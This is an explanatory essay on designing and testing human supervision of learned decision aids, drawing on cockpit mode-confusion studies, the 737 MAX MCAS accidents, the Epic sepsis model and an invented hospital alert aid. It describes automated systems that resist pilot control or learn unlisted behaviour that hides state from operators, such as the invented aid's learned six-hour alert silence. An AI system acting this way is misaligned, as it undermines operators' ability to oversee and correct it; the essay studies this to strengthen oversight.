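# Human supervision of learned decision aids with hidden state changes: how to design it, test it and certify it

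## What it takes to supervise a learned decision aid

A learned decision aid is a system, trained on data, that recommends, ranks or carries out decisions under a human operator. The operator supervises the aid while it works and can accept its output, override it or stop it. Hospitals use such aids to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) describes airline dispatchers who increasingly rely on neural networks for flight plans and can see little of how the networks produce them. A person usually remains accountable for the result.

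Supervision becomes difficult when the aid's internal state can change and alter its behaviour without changing what the screen shows. The operator then gives a familiar command, gets an unfamiliar response and can see nothing that explains the difference. Psychologists and engineers encountered this problem in process plants and cockpits long before machine learning was used there, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

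### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about control rooms, is the classic statement of the problem. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to regard the operator as unreliable and try to automate the job away, yet leave the operator every task they cannot work out how to automate. The operator is usually left to watch the automatic system for faults and take over when one appears.

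Vigilance experiments had shown by 1950 that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Industrial plants therefore rely on alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system itself breaks down. Requiring the operator to keep a log does little to help, since people can copy down figures without taking them in.

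Even an operator who never tired could not check in real time that a computer is following its rules, because plants install computers to decide faster than people and take more variables into account. The operator can only judge whether the computer's decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was too weak to make those decisions, it is a poor standard for checking them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so that operators see the trend only once it is beyond control. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously", and that where an operator must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that a person can follow, even if that makes it somewhat less efficient.

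Learned systems rarely meet that last condition. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, revisited the subject forty years later in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). She found that the old warnings still applied and added new ones, including that it is hard to understand such systems and to see their limits.

### Modes and hidden states

A mode is a condition of a system that determines how it responds to a given input or command. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) gives the example of airplane mode on a smartphone, in which the same phone with the same screen responds differently to what its owner does.

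A mode error is an action that is wrong in the active mode but would be right in the mode the operator believes is active. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, describe a remote control that works a television, a stereo, a video recorder and a cable box. A viewer presses the video button to start a film. The telephone rings, the viewer presses mute, and nothing happens, because mute is a television command and the remote is still in video mode. The buttons do not stay down and the remote has no display, so the viewer can tell the mode only by remembering which mode button they pressed last.

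The remote's mode is a hidden state, an internal condition that changes what the system does next but that the display does not show. (In work on recurrent neural networks, the term refers only to the numbers a network carries from one step to the next.) Hidden states produce automation surprises, in which an automated system does something its operator did not expect. One of the two researchers had such a surprise in his own car. On a rainy night he set the cruise control at 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator, drove at 60 for about ten miles and forgot about the setting, which the car did not indicate. On the exit ramp he lifted his foot to slow down. Just below 40 the cruise control took over again, and he lost control of the car as it sped into an intersection, which happened to be empty.

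Andre and Degani analysed the incident by asking what a driver would need in order to predict the car's behaviour. The driver needs a correct account of the system's states and the events that move it between them, a way to perceive those events, and a way to tell which state the system is in now. The car did not provide the last of these, because its switches sat in the same position whether the cruise control was only on or was holding a stored speed that the accelerator had overridden. A driver who understood the mechanism perfectly but did not remember setting it could not have predicted what the car would do when they lifted their foot off the accelerator. This is apparent non-determinism, in which a machine that follows fixed rules looks unpredictable because the display omits information that determines its response. Engineers find such gaps by comparing the machine model, which describes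 the system's states and the events that change them, with the user model, the simpler description that the display and training give the operator.

Mode awareness means knowing which mode is active, what it will do and what will change it. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper, traces mode problems to people misidentifying the mode, not understanding how it behaves or being unable to predict what follows. Korean Air Lines flight 007, which Soviet forces shot down in 1983, is probably an example. According to Barshi, part of the cause was that the crew did not recognise that their Boeing 747 had remained in "heading mode" and had never changed to "navigation mode". Simulator studies later found gaps in mode awareness among experienced airline pilots too.

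### Automation bias and the out-of-the-loop problem

A better display would have helped the viewer and the driver, but it helps less when the operator has stopped looking. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other available evidence, as when a driver obeys the navigation system past a sign that says the road is closed. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that the bias erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. People can also treat a system's silence as advice, a case covered in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* That paper distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which people do not consult contrary evidence within easy reach, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and defer to the system anyway. The difference matters to a designer because putting the evidence on the screen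 can help only with the weak form.

The out-of-the-loop problem is that when automation takes over control of a process, people lose awareness of it and the ability to step in. "Loop" is short for control loop, the cycle of sensing a change and responding to it. In *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) trace the phrase to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, in which a computer could direct the planes and leave the controller out of the loop. They found that researchers disagreed about its meaning. Some applied it to any driver who had given up the steering wheel and pedals, and others only to drivers who had stopped monitoring the road. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues use both physical control and monitoring in their definition, which includes an intermediate position, "on the loop", for a driver who has handed over control but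 still monitors the road.

### Three sources of opacity

A display can omit a state for quite different reasons, and the reason determines who is in a position to put it right.

Sometimes the designers know the state and do not display it. The engineers of the cruise control, for example, built in a stored speed but gave the driver no lamp for it. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* examined a similar case in hospital software, an alert in the paediatric intensive care unit of Mott Children's Hospital in Michigan. The alert stops only if the nurse completes a follow-up form exactly as required, and incomplete forms produced some of the unit's excess alerts. A nurse who does not know this rule sees only that the alert keeps coming back. Because somebody can look up such a rule, it can be added to the screen or the training course.

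Designers cannot look up a state that arose in training and that nobody listed. An early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning aid that the software company Epic supplies with its patient records, shows how a system can come to depend on something its makers never specified. Researchers suspect that some of its input data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024). They tested how well the model distinguished patients with sepsis from the rest, on a scale where guessing scores about 50 percent. The trade publication HealthITAnalytics reports that the model scored 87 percent with predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62 percent with only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and about 53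 percent with only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Most of the model's apparent skill disappeared once the researchers excluded the period in which doctors were already acting. Epic replied, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that hospitals with other workflows had published evidence of benefit to patients. That may be true, but it does not remove the hidden dependence. Endsley said in an interview for the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes* that when even the programmers do not know why the software behaves as it does, everyone else, including the operator, is guessing.

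An aid can also become opaque through a change made outside its normal operation, such as an update, a new setting, or a supplier's switch to another model behind the same screen. Epic has since issued a second version of its sepsis model. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that each health system chooses the score at which this version raises an alert and may have the model reweighted to suit its own patients. Any of these changes alters what an alert means, so the same alert may mean different things to a nurse who moves between two hospitals. Somebody knows that such a change took place, but perhaps not all of its effects, because an update can introduce trained states that the old version did not have.

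### An invented example: the hospital warning aid

This example and its figures are invented. A ward uses a learned aid that monitors every patient's record and raises an alert when a patient seems about to deteriorate. A nurse who thinks an alert is false presses a button to dismiss it. If fresh laboratory values for that patient are arriving, the aid sends no more alerts about them for ten minutes, then alerts again if the danger signs persist. If no fresh values are arriving, it sends none for six hours, but the screen looks the same in both cases.

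The aid learned that rule in training; nobody wrote it. The developers trained the aid on old records to catch deterioration early while having few of its alerts dismissed. In those records, a steady flow of test results usually meant that a doctor was already worried, and a second alert was often right. When no results were coming in, nurses mostly dismissed the second alert as well. From this pattern, the aid learned two different lengths of time to stay silent before alerting again, and no design document mentions either.

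Real hospital data contain patterns that could give rise to such a rule. The review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* notes that the time of day when a doctor orders a laboratory test predicts death, in some cases better than the test result does. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* notes that the absence of particular tests may also carry clinical information, and that some of this information remains available to the trained model.

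According to the same review, hospitals collect routine blood samples early in the morning so that results are ready for doctors' rounds three or four hours later. A nurse who works mornings on the invented ward would therefore mostly encounter the ten-minute silence and learn to use the button to postpone alerts briefly. One evening at eight, this nurse dismisses an alert for a patient whose last results came in before noon. The patient gets worse at ten, but the aid will not alert again until two in the morning. The dismissal was a mode error, and the hidden state was the length of the silence. If the nurse takes the lack of alerts as a sign that the patient is stable, automation bias adds to the harm.

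Tuttle and colleagues studied the second Epic model in nearly 32,000 hospital stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. Where an alert preceded sepsis, half of the alerts came no more than two hours ahead and three quarters no more than five, so a six-hour silence would have outlasted the warning time in most of these cases. Many hospitals allow muting to spare their staff, so the study also calculated the effect of muting the model for eight hours after each alert. Judged prediction by prediction, the model scored 0.62 without muting and 0.53 with it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score probably fell because patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off false alarms early, and the mute then covers the hours when a true alert would come. Other hospitals have reported better scores for the unmuted model, so the size of the loss may differ elsewhere. Nurses still have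 good reason to dismiss alerts, since this evaluation found about 24 false ones for every true one.

### Approving decisions and watching a system act

An operator can supervise by approving each decision the aid proposes before it takes effect. Each decision then comes with a prompt and, in principle, time to look at the evidence. But automation bias can lead operators to approve by reflex, and checking takes effort. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which operators performed worse with computer help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

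Watching a system that acts is a different job because the system goes ahead unless the operator stops it, and nothing prompts the operator when it should be stopped. The operator has to know the current mode, notice the need to step in and do so before the harm is done. Barshi illustrates the burden with a coffee maker. Its owner normally sets the timer and goes to sleep. Someone who had to supervise the machine through the night would need an indicator of its current state, training in the order of its states and the conditions under which a change might fail, and perhaps an alarm clock set to ring just before each change.

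A range of designs lies between the two jobs. Jalaeian and colleagues rank displays by how much they intervene in the user's work, from showing information, through highlighting, recommending and interrupting, to blocking the user's work and taking control. Their example of automation that did not yield control to people is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software kept pushing the nose down while the pilots fought to regain control. Two crashes killed 346 people. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) describes the general danger that a system acts correctly for the world its internal model represents while the real world is different. Woods (2025) expects more such misbehaviour as people delegate more authority to AI agents, with larger consequences as the agents become more capable.

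The invented hospital aid is only partly supervised by approval. A nurse rules on every alert, but the aid sets the length of the silence that follows without anyone's approval. An auditor who checked only that a nurse had responded to each alert would find no fault with the supervision on the evening when the patient got worse.

### The order of work

Anyone building this kind of supervision, or judging whether it is real, can begin with aviation, where researchers have observed trained people losing track of automated systems under controlled conditions. The next step is to list what the operator must be able to do. This list makes the phrase "meaningful human control" specific. The phrase means that a person can understand, influence and answer for what the system does, beyond being formally in charge.

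Once the machine's states are listed, an engineer can compare the machine model with the user model to check whether the display shows enough to predict the machine's behavior. This comparison covers only the listed states, so for a learned aid, engineers must then search for unlisted ones. They use the findings to design the display, the alerts and the means of taking over. They then test whether real operators notice a change of state and respond in time.

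The evidence must also meet regulators' own standards of proof. Much of it goes into a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case must establish the safety credit, which is the share of risk reduction attributed to the operator. On the invented ward, a hospital that counted on nurses to catch whatever the aid missed would have to show that the nurses could do so during a six-hour silence they did not know about. Approval applies only to one version of the aid and to operators with a certain level of practice. Updates change the aid and operators lose skill through disuse, so the checks must continue for as long as the aid is in service.

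## Learn from how pilots lost track of their autopilots

The autopilot of a modern airliner is part of a flight management system, a group of computers that can fly a programmed route from shortly after takeoff to landing. Pilots can enter a whole route on a keyboard, with speeds and altitudes, and the system follows it without further input. They can also set a single target, such as a heading, on a separate panel, and the system holds it until they change it. Each way of flying is called a mode, and the pilots' main display shows the active modes as short codes. The system in the Boeing 737-300 had at least five ways to change altitude.

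Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how well airline pilots kept track of this system. They first surveyed 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline. Of the 135 who replied, about two thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 percent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Pilots who had been surprised were probably more likely to reply, so these percentages may be too high, and the incidents the pilots described are more useful. Of these reports, 38 concerned trouble with how the system calculates a descent, 28 concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded, and 54 concerned rejected entries. The airline used three slightly different versions of the software, and an entry format that worked in one could fail in another.

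### The simulator study

Sarter and Woods then designed a flight to put pilots into these situations. Twenty airline pilots each made the flight of about 60 minutes from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had line experience on the aircraft and averaged about 1,000 hours in automated cockpits. The other six were about to finish their training on it. An instructor sat in the other seat and also played air traffic control. An observer behind them introduced failures and recorded what each pilot did. In quiet phases of the flight, the pilots answered questions about what the system would do next.

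The pilots handled routine work well. Fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty changing the route, flying a holding pattern or setting up an approach. The gaps appeared in unusual situations that would leave a pilot little time.

Just before takeoff, the pilots had to say how they would abort at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle moves the thrust levers towards takeoff thrust, and advances them again if a pilot pulls them back. From 64 knots on, the levers stay where the pilot puts them. A pilot who wants to stop at 40 knots must therefore disconnect the autothrottle. Sixteen of the 20 pilots said they would pull the levers back, reverse thrust and brake, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When asked about this directly, three of the 16 realised what they had missed, and two were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand.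 One of the four who answered correctly believed that disconnecting was standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise.

Two codes on the display mark these stages of the takeoff roll. "N1" means the autothrottle is setting the thrust, and "THR HOLD" means the pilot can now move the levers. Five pilots predicted both codes, twelve predicted one and three predicted neither.

The pilots also had to explain how they would leave approach mode if a controller told them to turn away from other traffic on the final descent. Once the aircraft has locked on to the runway's radio beams, neither pressing the approach button again nor selecting another mode cancels approach mode. Only three pilots could name all three methods that work, and seven knew none of them.

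At about 3,000 feet, the simulated aircraft lost the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The aircraft kept descending at its current rate. The glideslope indicator and the bars that show the pilot how to steer vanished from the main attitude display, and a warning flag appeared only on a standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display. Only about half could explain how the loss would affect the flight.

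Line experience helped with some of this. Five of the six new pilots and two of the 14 experienced ones entered a target at least once and then forgot to activate the mode needed to reach it. Few tasks showed a difference this large, however, and experienced pilots had most of the same gaps in the unusual situations. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

The sample was small, and several of the tests measured what pilots could explain, which may differ from what they would do. Some pilots argued that in a real aborted takeoff they could hold the levers back. Sarter and Woods doubted this, because a pilot who does not expect the levers to advance has no reason to guard against it. The lost glideslope is better evidence, since the pilots had to notice it without a prompt. Nobody timed them exactly, but the instructor had told them not to hurry, and a busy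 flight would probably have made noticing harder.

### Why the pilots lost track

One cause is that the system can change modes without a command, either because the aircraft has reached a target or because a protective limit applies. In the incidents that pilots reported most often, the system was holding a chosen rate of climb or descent when the airspeed left its permitted range, and it switched to another mode to correct the airspeed. That rate could then change dramatically although nobody had touched the controls.

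A pilot can also change the mode without meaning to. Sarter and Woods describe the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990, in which the pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude selected earlier, the entry also activated a mode called "open descent", which idled the engines, controlled speed with the pitch of the nose and did not apply the programmed altitude limits. The pilot probably did not expect a mode change and so had no reason to check for one. The crew noticed the change ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines idling.

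Feedback was also weak. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) reviewed this work and related studies and concluded that crews generally discover a misunderstanding when the aircraft does something odd, and seldom from the displays. By then they may have little time to respond. The mode codes are easy to miss, and some displays are easy to misread. In one aircraft, pilots entered either a rate of descent or an angle of descent in the same window, where 2,500 feet per minute and 2.5 degrees looked almost the same.

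Often the necessary information was in the cockpit, but the pilot had to find it and work out what it meant. One crew in the 1993 survey had levelled off at 29,000 feet because a controller told them to, but they had not updated the entry on a computer page that still gave the original plan of 31,000. The aircraft therefore flew past the point where it should have begun its descent, and its airspeed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When the pilots started the descent themselves, the system flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to regain the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

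Pilots also had incomplete or wrong mental models of how the system worked. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked 202 airline pilots to explain events in which a properly working system had done something unexpected, and obtained 178 usable questionnaires. In the simplest event, the autopilot overshot the radio beam that marks the line of the runway after a sharp turn towards it. Eighty-three percent of the pilots who received this question gave only acceptable explanations. A pilot steering by hand would face the same difficulty, which made the event easy to explain.

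About half the pilots could explain why an aircraft kept climbing after the pilot had entered a lower altitude, a situation similar to the one at Bangalore. The aircraft had already begun to capture the old altitude and no longer responded to new entries. Only 21 percent could explain why an aircraft missed altitude limits the pilot had programmed correctly. The system calculates such a descent from data the pilot cannot easily see, and manual flying involves no similar calculation. Flight experience did not predict who answered well. The questions gave few details, and some concerned aircraft the respondent did not fly, so the low scores partly reflect a hard test. The steep drop in scores from the simple event to the complex one is more informative than any single percentage.

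Pilots have few chances to correct these mistakes through practice, because the situations that expose them, such as low-speed aborted takeoffs and lost glideslopes, are rare. Pilots can also avoid what they do not understand by using a few familiar modes. Even when a gap in their understanding matters, weak feedback may keep them from learning that it did. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that their courses covered a set of basic modes and that pilots learned the rest in service. An operator can therefore work with a system for years without discovering that they misunderstand it.

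### The 737 MAX trim system

In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, pilots faced a control whose effects depended on something they could not see. Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain the mechanism in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*. Tilting the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface at the tail, pushes the nose up or down. This adjustment, called trim, spares the pilot from holding constant pressure on the control column. An electric motor moves the stabiliser on command from thumb switches on the pilots' controls or from one of three automatic sources: the autopilot, the speed trim system and the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing designed MCAS to make the MAX feel and pitch like the previous generation of the 737.

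An automatic source can fail and keep the motor running, so the aircraft has a safety switch under the cockpit floor. The switch stops the motor when a pilot moves the column against the direction of the trim. For example, if the autopilot is trimming the nose down, pulling the column back stops the motor. MCAS has to create forward pressure on the column while the pilot is pulling it back, which the switch would have prevented. The design therefore disables the switch while MCAS is active, so pulling the column back does not stop MCAS from trimming the nose down.

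The pilot may not know which source is moving the stabiliser and so cannot predict whether pulling will help. Like the cruise control, the system appears non-deterministic, but pilots had far less time to work it out. Barshi and colleagues argue that formally comparing the machine model with the user model could have exposed the conflict during design.

In the Lion Air flight 610 accident of October 2018, the trouble began before MCAS activated. A sensor on the left side was sending false readings of the wing's angle to the airflow. As the aircraft left the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of an imminent stall, and it kept shaking. Other alerts showed that the left and right computers had different values for airspeed and altitude, but the pilots had to work out which side was right. Then they retracted the flaps, which armed MCAS, a system they did not know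 existed.

The captain countered the first nose-down command with the thumb switch and had the flaps partly extended again. MCAS cannot activate with the flaps out, and the flight could have landed safely if they had stayed out, but they were retracted. MCAS activated 21 times in succession. Each time, the captain restored the trim with the thumb switch without saying what he was doing. He then asked the first officer to take over. The first officer did not use the switch enough, and the aircraft dived into the water.

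Barshi and colleagues infer much of what the pilots were thinking from a cockpit voice transcript, so that part of the account is uncertain. A clearer display would not have corrected the false sensor readings, either. Still, the captain had found an action that worked, and nothing in the cockpit showed his colleague how much depended on it. The crew of the second flight, operated by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, had supposedly learned about MCAS and how to disable it. They crashed too, so telling operators that a mode exists may not be enough. How far a certifier may rely on a crew to recognise such a fault in time is a question of safety credit.

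### How often pilots are surprised

Most automation surprises end without harm. In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three surprises a year. The typical respondent flew 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise per hundred flights. Fewer than a tenth of the surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state, and a pilot could expect one serious enough to report every one to three years.

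The figure of about two mode confusions per pilot per year comes from *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* (Albano, Fregnani and de Andrade, 2022). They put an anonymous questionnaire online in June 2021, and 145 pilots answered. Respondents reported an average of 2.01 ± 0.40 mode confusions in their last year of operations. A third reported none, and about half reported one to three. The researchers recruited volunteers through a pilots' association and message groups, and 81 percent of respondents flew the Boeing 737, so the figure is weak evidence about other aircraft. It is also a narrower count than the Dutch one, because automation can surprise a pilot who knows which mode is active.

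Both surveys miss the confusions that nobody noticed, which matters for a dispute about what causes surprises. In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) used the Dutch answers to examine whether pilots are surprised because they trust the automation too much and stop checking it, or because they fit what they see into their current understanding until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore. They concluded that the answers favoured the second explanation. Of the pilots who described a surprise, 59 percent said it had not changed their trust in the automation, 89 percent had discovered it themselves, and few blamed excessive trust.

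The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Complacent pilots are unlikely to notice their own complacency, and the data omit the surprises they missed. In nearly two thirds of cases, the pilots named a system malfunction as a cause. De Boer and Dekker inferred that the pilots had not understood a system that was working normally. This is plausible because aircraft systems are very reliable, but a questionnaire cannot confirm it.

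Alerts revealed only 7 percent of the surprises in the Dutch survey and about 1 percent of the confusions in the Brazilian one. When Albano and colleagues asked for the best remedy, the most common answer, at 35 percent, was to monitor the mode codes and call out changes. But they cite an earlier study in which pilots spent less than 5 percent of their viewing time on those codes. Woods and Sarter also found that telling pilots to watch the codes more closely generally does not work.

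### The safety record

Flying did become safer as cockpits became more automated. The worldwide accident rate per flight fell by more than half between 2001 and 2019. Mauro and colleagues credit automation with greatly reducing problems due to fatigue and making navigation more precise, and Woods and Sarter also accept that it brought safety benefits. None of them proposes going back to manual flight. But a new kind of accident can appear even while the overall rate falls, so a designer still has to ask whether the same automation would have been safer still if pilots could follow it better.

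Woods and Sarter give two reasons why the weaknesses they found cause so few accidents. Pilots and airlines work around them, for example by restricting the use of troublesome modes or passing on warnings about them. And a surprise usually becomes dangerous only when combined with another problem, such as fatigue, poor coordination between the pilots or a late handover of control. This account is hard to refute, because any uneventful flight can be credited to the pilots' skill. The simulator study gives it some independent support, since pilots who handled routine tasks well had serious gaps that those tasks did not reveal.

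Handovers from automated to manual control deserve particular attention. *Leans Illusion in Hexapod Simulator Facilitates Erroneous Responses to Artificial Horizon*, a study of how pilots read their instruments, cites an analysis in which more than 60 percent of investigated accidents involved manual handling errors, often together with a transition from automated control. Pilots often take over because something has already gone wrong, so this does not prove that the automation caused the errors. But it does show that a system's average performance is a poor guide to what happens when a person has to step in.

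The safety record also depends on the whole system, including two pilots, simulator training and an industry that investigates its accidents. A hospital that buys a learned aid but has none of these cannot assume the same record.

### Which causes carry over

Some of the causes depend on the design of a particular cockpit. Pilots seem to have forgotten to activate a mode partly because they typed the target on one unit and had to press the button on another. The main sign of a lost glideslope was something missing from the screen. On the MAX, one automatic source could bypass a safety switch, and the pilots had to settle disagreements between the computers on the two sides. Engineers can correct faults like these once they know about them, and a builder of hospital software will not meet them in the same form.

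Other causes can affect any supervised system. Operators can lose track of a system that changes its own behaviour, shows little of the change and leaves them with an incomplete understanding of how it works. Woods and Sarter concluded that automation surprises are most likely when these three conditions occur together. They also observed that demands on the operator increase as a problem becomes more serious, so a system that is hard to question or redirect adds the most work when the operator is already busiest. In the Brazilian survey, high workload tied with poor awareness of the situation or mode as the top cause pilots named.

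Woods and Sarter report the same patterns outside aviation, in studies of doctors using computerised equipment in critical care. Woods took part in several of those studies, so they are not fully independent evidence. *Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles* applies the same diagnosis of weak feedback and inaccurate mental models to cars that adjust their speed to the traffic ahead.

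The invented hospital aid shares these conditions. Its dismiss button can silence it for a short or a long time, much as pulling the control column on the MAX had two outcomes depending on which system was trimming.

Sarter and Woods could mark a pilot's answer as wrong because engineers knew the speed at which the autothrottle releases the levers. The problem is harder on the invented ward, where nobody could mark a nurse's answer about the six-hour silence because neither the hospital nor the developers know it exists.

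## State what the operator must be able to do

The claim that "a human is in control" is almost impossible to disprove. The invented hospital could have made this claim even on the evening when the patient got worse. It is more useful to specify what the operator must be able to do, because an observer could then disprove the claim by watching the operator work. Most ideas about what to specify come from the literature on meaningful human control.

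### From weapons to decision aids

The phrase "meaningful human control" began in the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a non-governmental organisation, coined it in 2013 when he urged the British government to regulate such weapons and called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The philosopher Nathan Wood traces this history in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026) and objects that such a rule would outlaw existing anti-missile systems, which often fire without a person approving each shot. The United Nations expert group on these weapons now speaks of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", probably because some states found the older phrase too political. Researchers have also applied the older phrase to medicine, driverless cars and AI in general.

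Five years after Moyes coined the term "meaningful human control", engineers and policymakers still had no detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They began by explaining why a person's presence is not enough. The person may only press a button whenever a light comes on, or may influence one part of a system but not the part that matters most. The nurse, for example, can dismiss an alert but cannot set how long it then stays silent. A person with real influence may also misjudge what the system can do, or be unable to respond properly under the circumstances.

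### Tracking and tracing

Their theory builds on an account of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that account, people control an action if the process that led to it would have responded to good reasons for acting differently, and if that process is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of the process and derive two necessary conditions.

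The tracking condition requires a system to respond, in a way that people can verify, to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Those reasons depend on facts, so the system must also register the relevant facts. Correct results are not sufficient evidence that it does. One image classifier labelled new pictures of wolves and huskies correctly, but it relied on the snow in the background, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. To find this out, a tester has to change the background and keep the animal the same.

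An engineer could examine the hospital aid in the same way. How long it stays silent should depend on the patient's condition. If two patients are equally ill, and the aid stays silent for ten minutes about one and six hours about the other only because one has laboratory results arriving, it is tracking the arrival of results instead of the illness.

The condition does not specify whose reasons count, so they may be those of a designer or a legislator. For example, an automated car should follow traffic law even when its driver would rather not. A system that satisfies the tracking condition is not necessarily good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has control of it and is therefore culpable. Designers can also satisfy the condition by simplifying the system's surroundings. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control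 if it has a lane to itself.

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use understands its capabilities and possible effects, and also understands that others may hold them responsible for it. The same person must meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody does, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon.

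The hospital aid seems to fail the condition more plainly, since nobody knows about the six-hour silence. However, a person who is merely "in the position to understand" the system also meets the condition, and a developer might say that anyone could have found the rule with enough testing. An auditor therefore has to decide how much searching the condition requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly answer this by giving operators a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers a duty not to make that check unduly difficult.

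Wood thinks the tracking condition asks too much. He imagines a smart thermostat that keeps his office at the temperature he likes. One day, when he is wearing a thick sweater, it lowers the heating, although he is expecting a colleague whom the cold could make ill. The thermostat cannot respond to the colleague's needs, but Wood says it is still under his control and he has simply neglected a duty. He thinks people can control a machine through limits they set in advance. His example is an anti-tank weapon that cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer. A user who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or use it only at night, when no farmers are out on their machines.

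This is a good objection to any theory that requires the machine itself to weigh moral reasons. It is less damaging to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, which allows people to supply the reasons and adapt the surroundings. Wood's alternative also depends on what the user knows. Users can work around the anti-tank weapon's weakness because they know about it, but a nurse cannot do the same for a silence that nobody has discovered. Wood requires users to know a system well enough to reasonably foresee its results, and he excludes systems that keep learning in the field. On either theory, someone has to know the circumstances in which the aid behaves differently.

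### Four conditions for the person at the screen

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole arrangement of people and machines, and both could hold although the nurse on duty can do nothing useful. A claim about the nurse needs conditions that apply to the nurse. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four, on the assumption that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk:

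- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. "Pseudo-options" do not count, such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to act well. This includes what the system is doing, which state it is in, how to intervene and what each intervention will bring about. They may be ignorant of the rest.
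- Self-control: the person can choose a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can remove this ability, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk and gives other people's interests their proper weight.

The dismiss button gives the nurse causal power, but the nurse lacks epistemic access to the length of the silence that follows.

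Sterz and colleagues hold that moral responsibility requires causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and that the three together are sufficient. On this view, a hospital cannot consistently blame the nurse for the silence while admitting that the nurse had no way of knowing about it. Overseers of machines seem to share this intuition. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one.

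Measures that support one condition can weaken another. If nurses must justify every override in writing, they may pay closer attention, or they may stop overriding the aid even when they know it is wrong. A second duty can also compete with oversight. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must hire the best candidates and also correct a hiring system's unfairness. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough, so whoever writes a control claim has to set the thresholds.

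The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, took up the four conditions in its guidance *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The guidance puts much of the burden on organisations, and its cases show that what an operator can do depends partly on what managers allow and reward. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff who were supposed to review automated debt notices had targets that rewarded volume, and many processed the notices without proper review.

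The EDPS's short list restates the conditions from Sterz and colleagues but replaces self-control with authority to override the system. Authority matters, but a nurse at the end of a long night shift may have it and still be too tired to pay attention. The guidance discusses attention elsewhere, but an auditor who works only from the short list would miss it.

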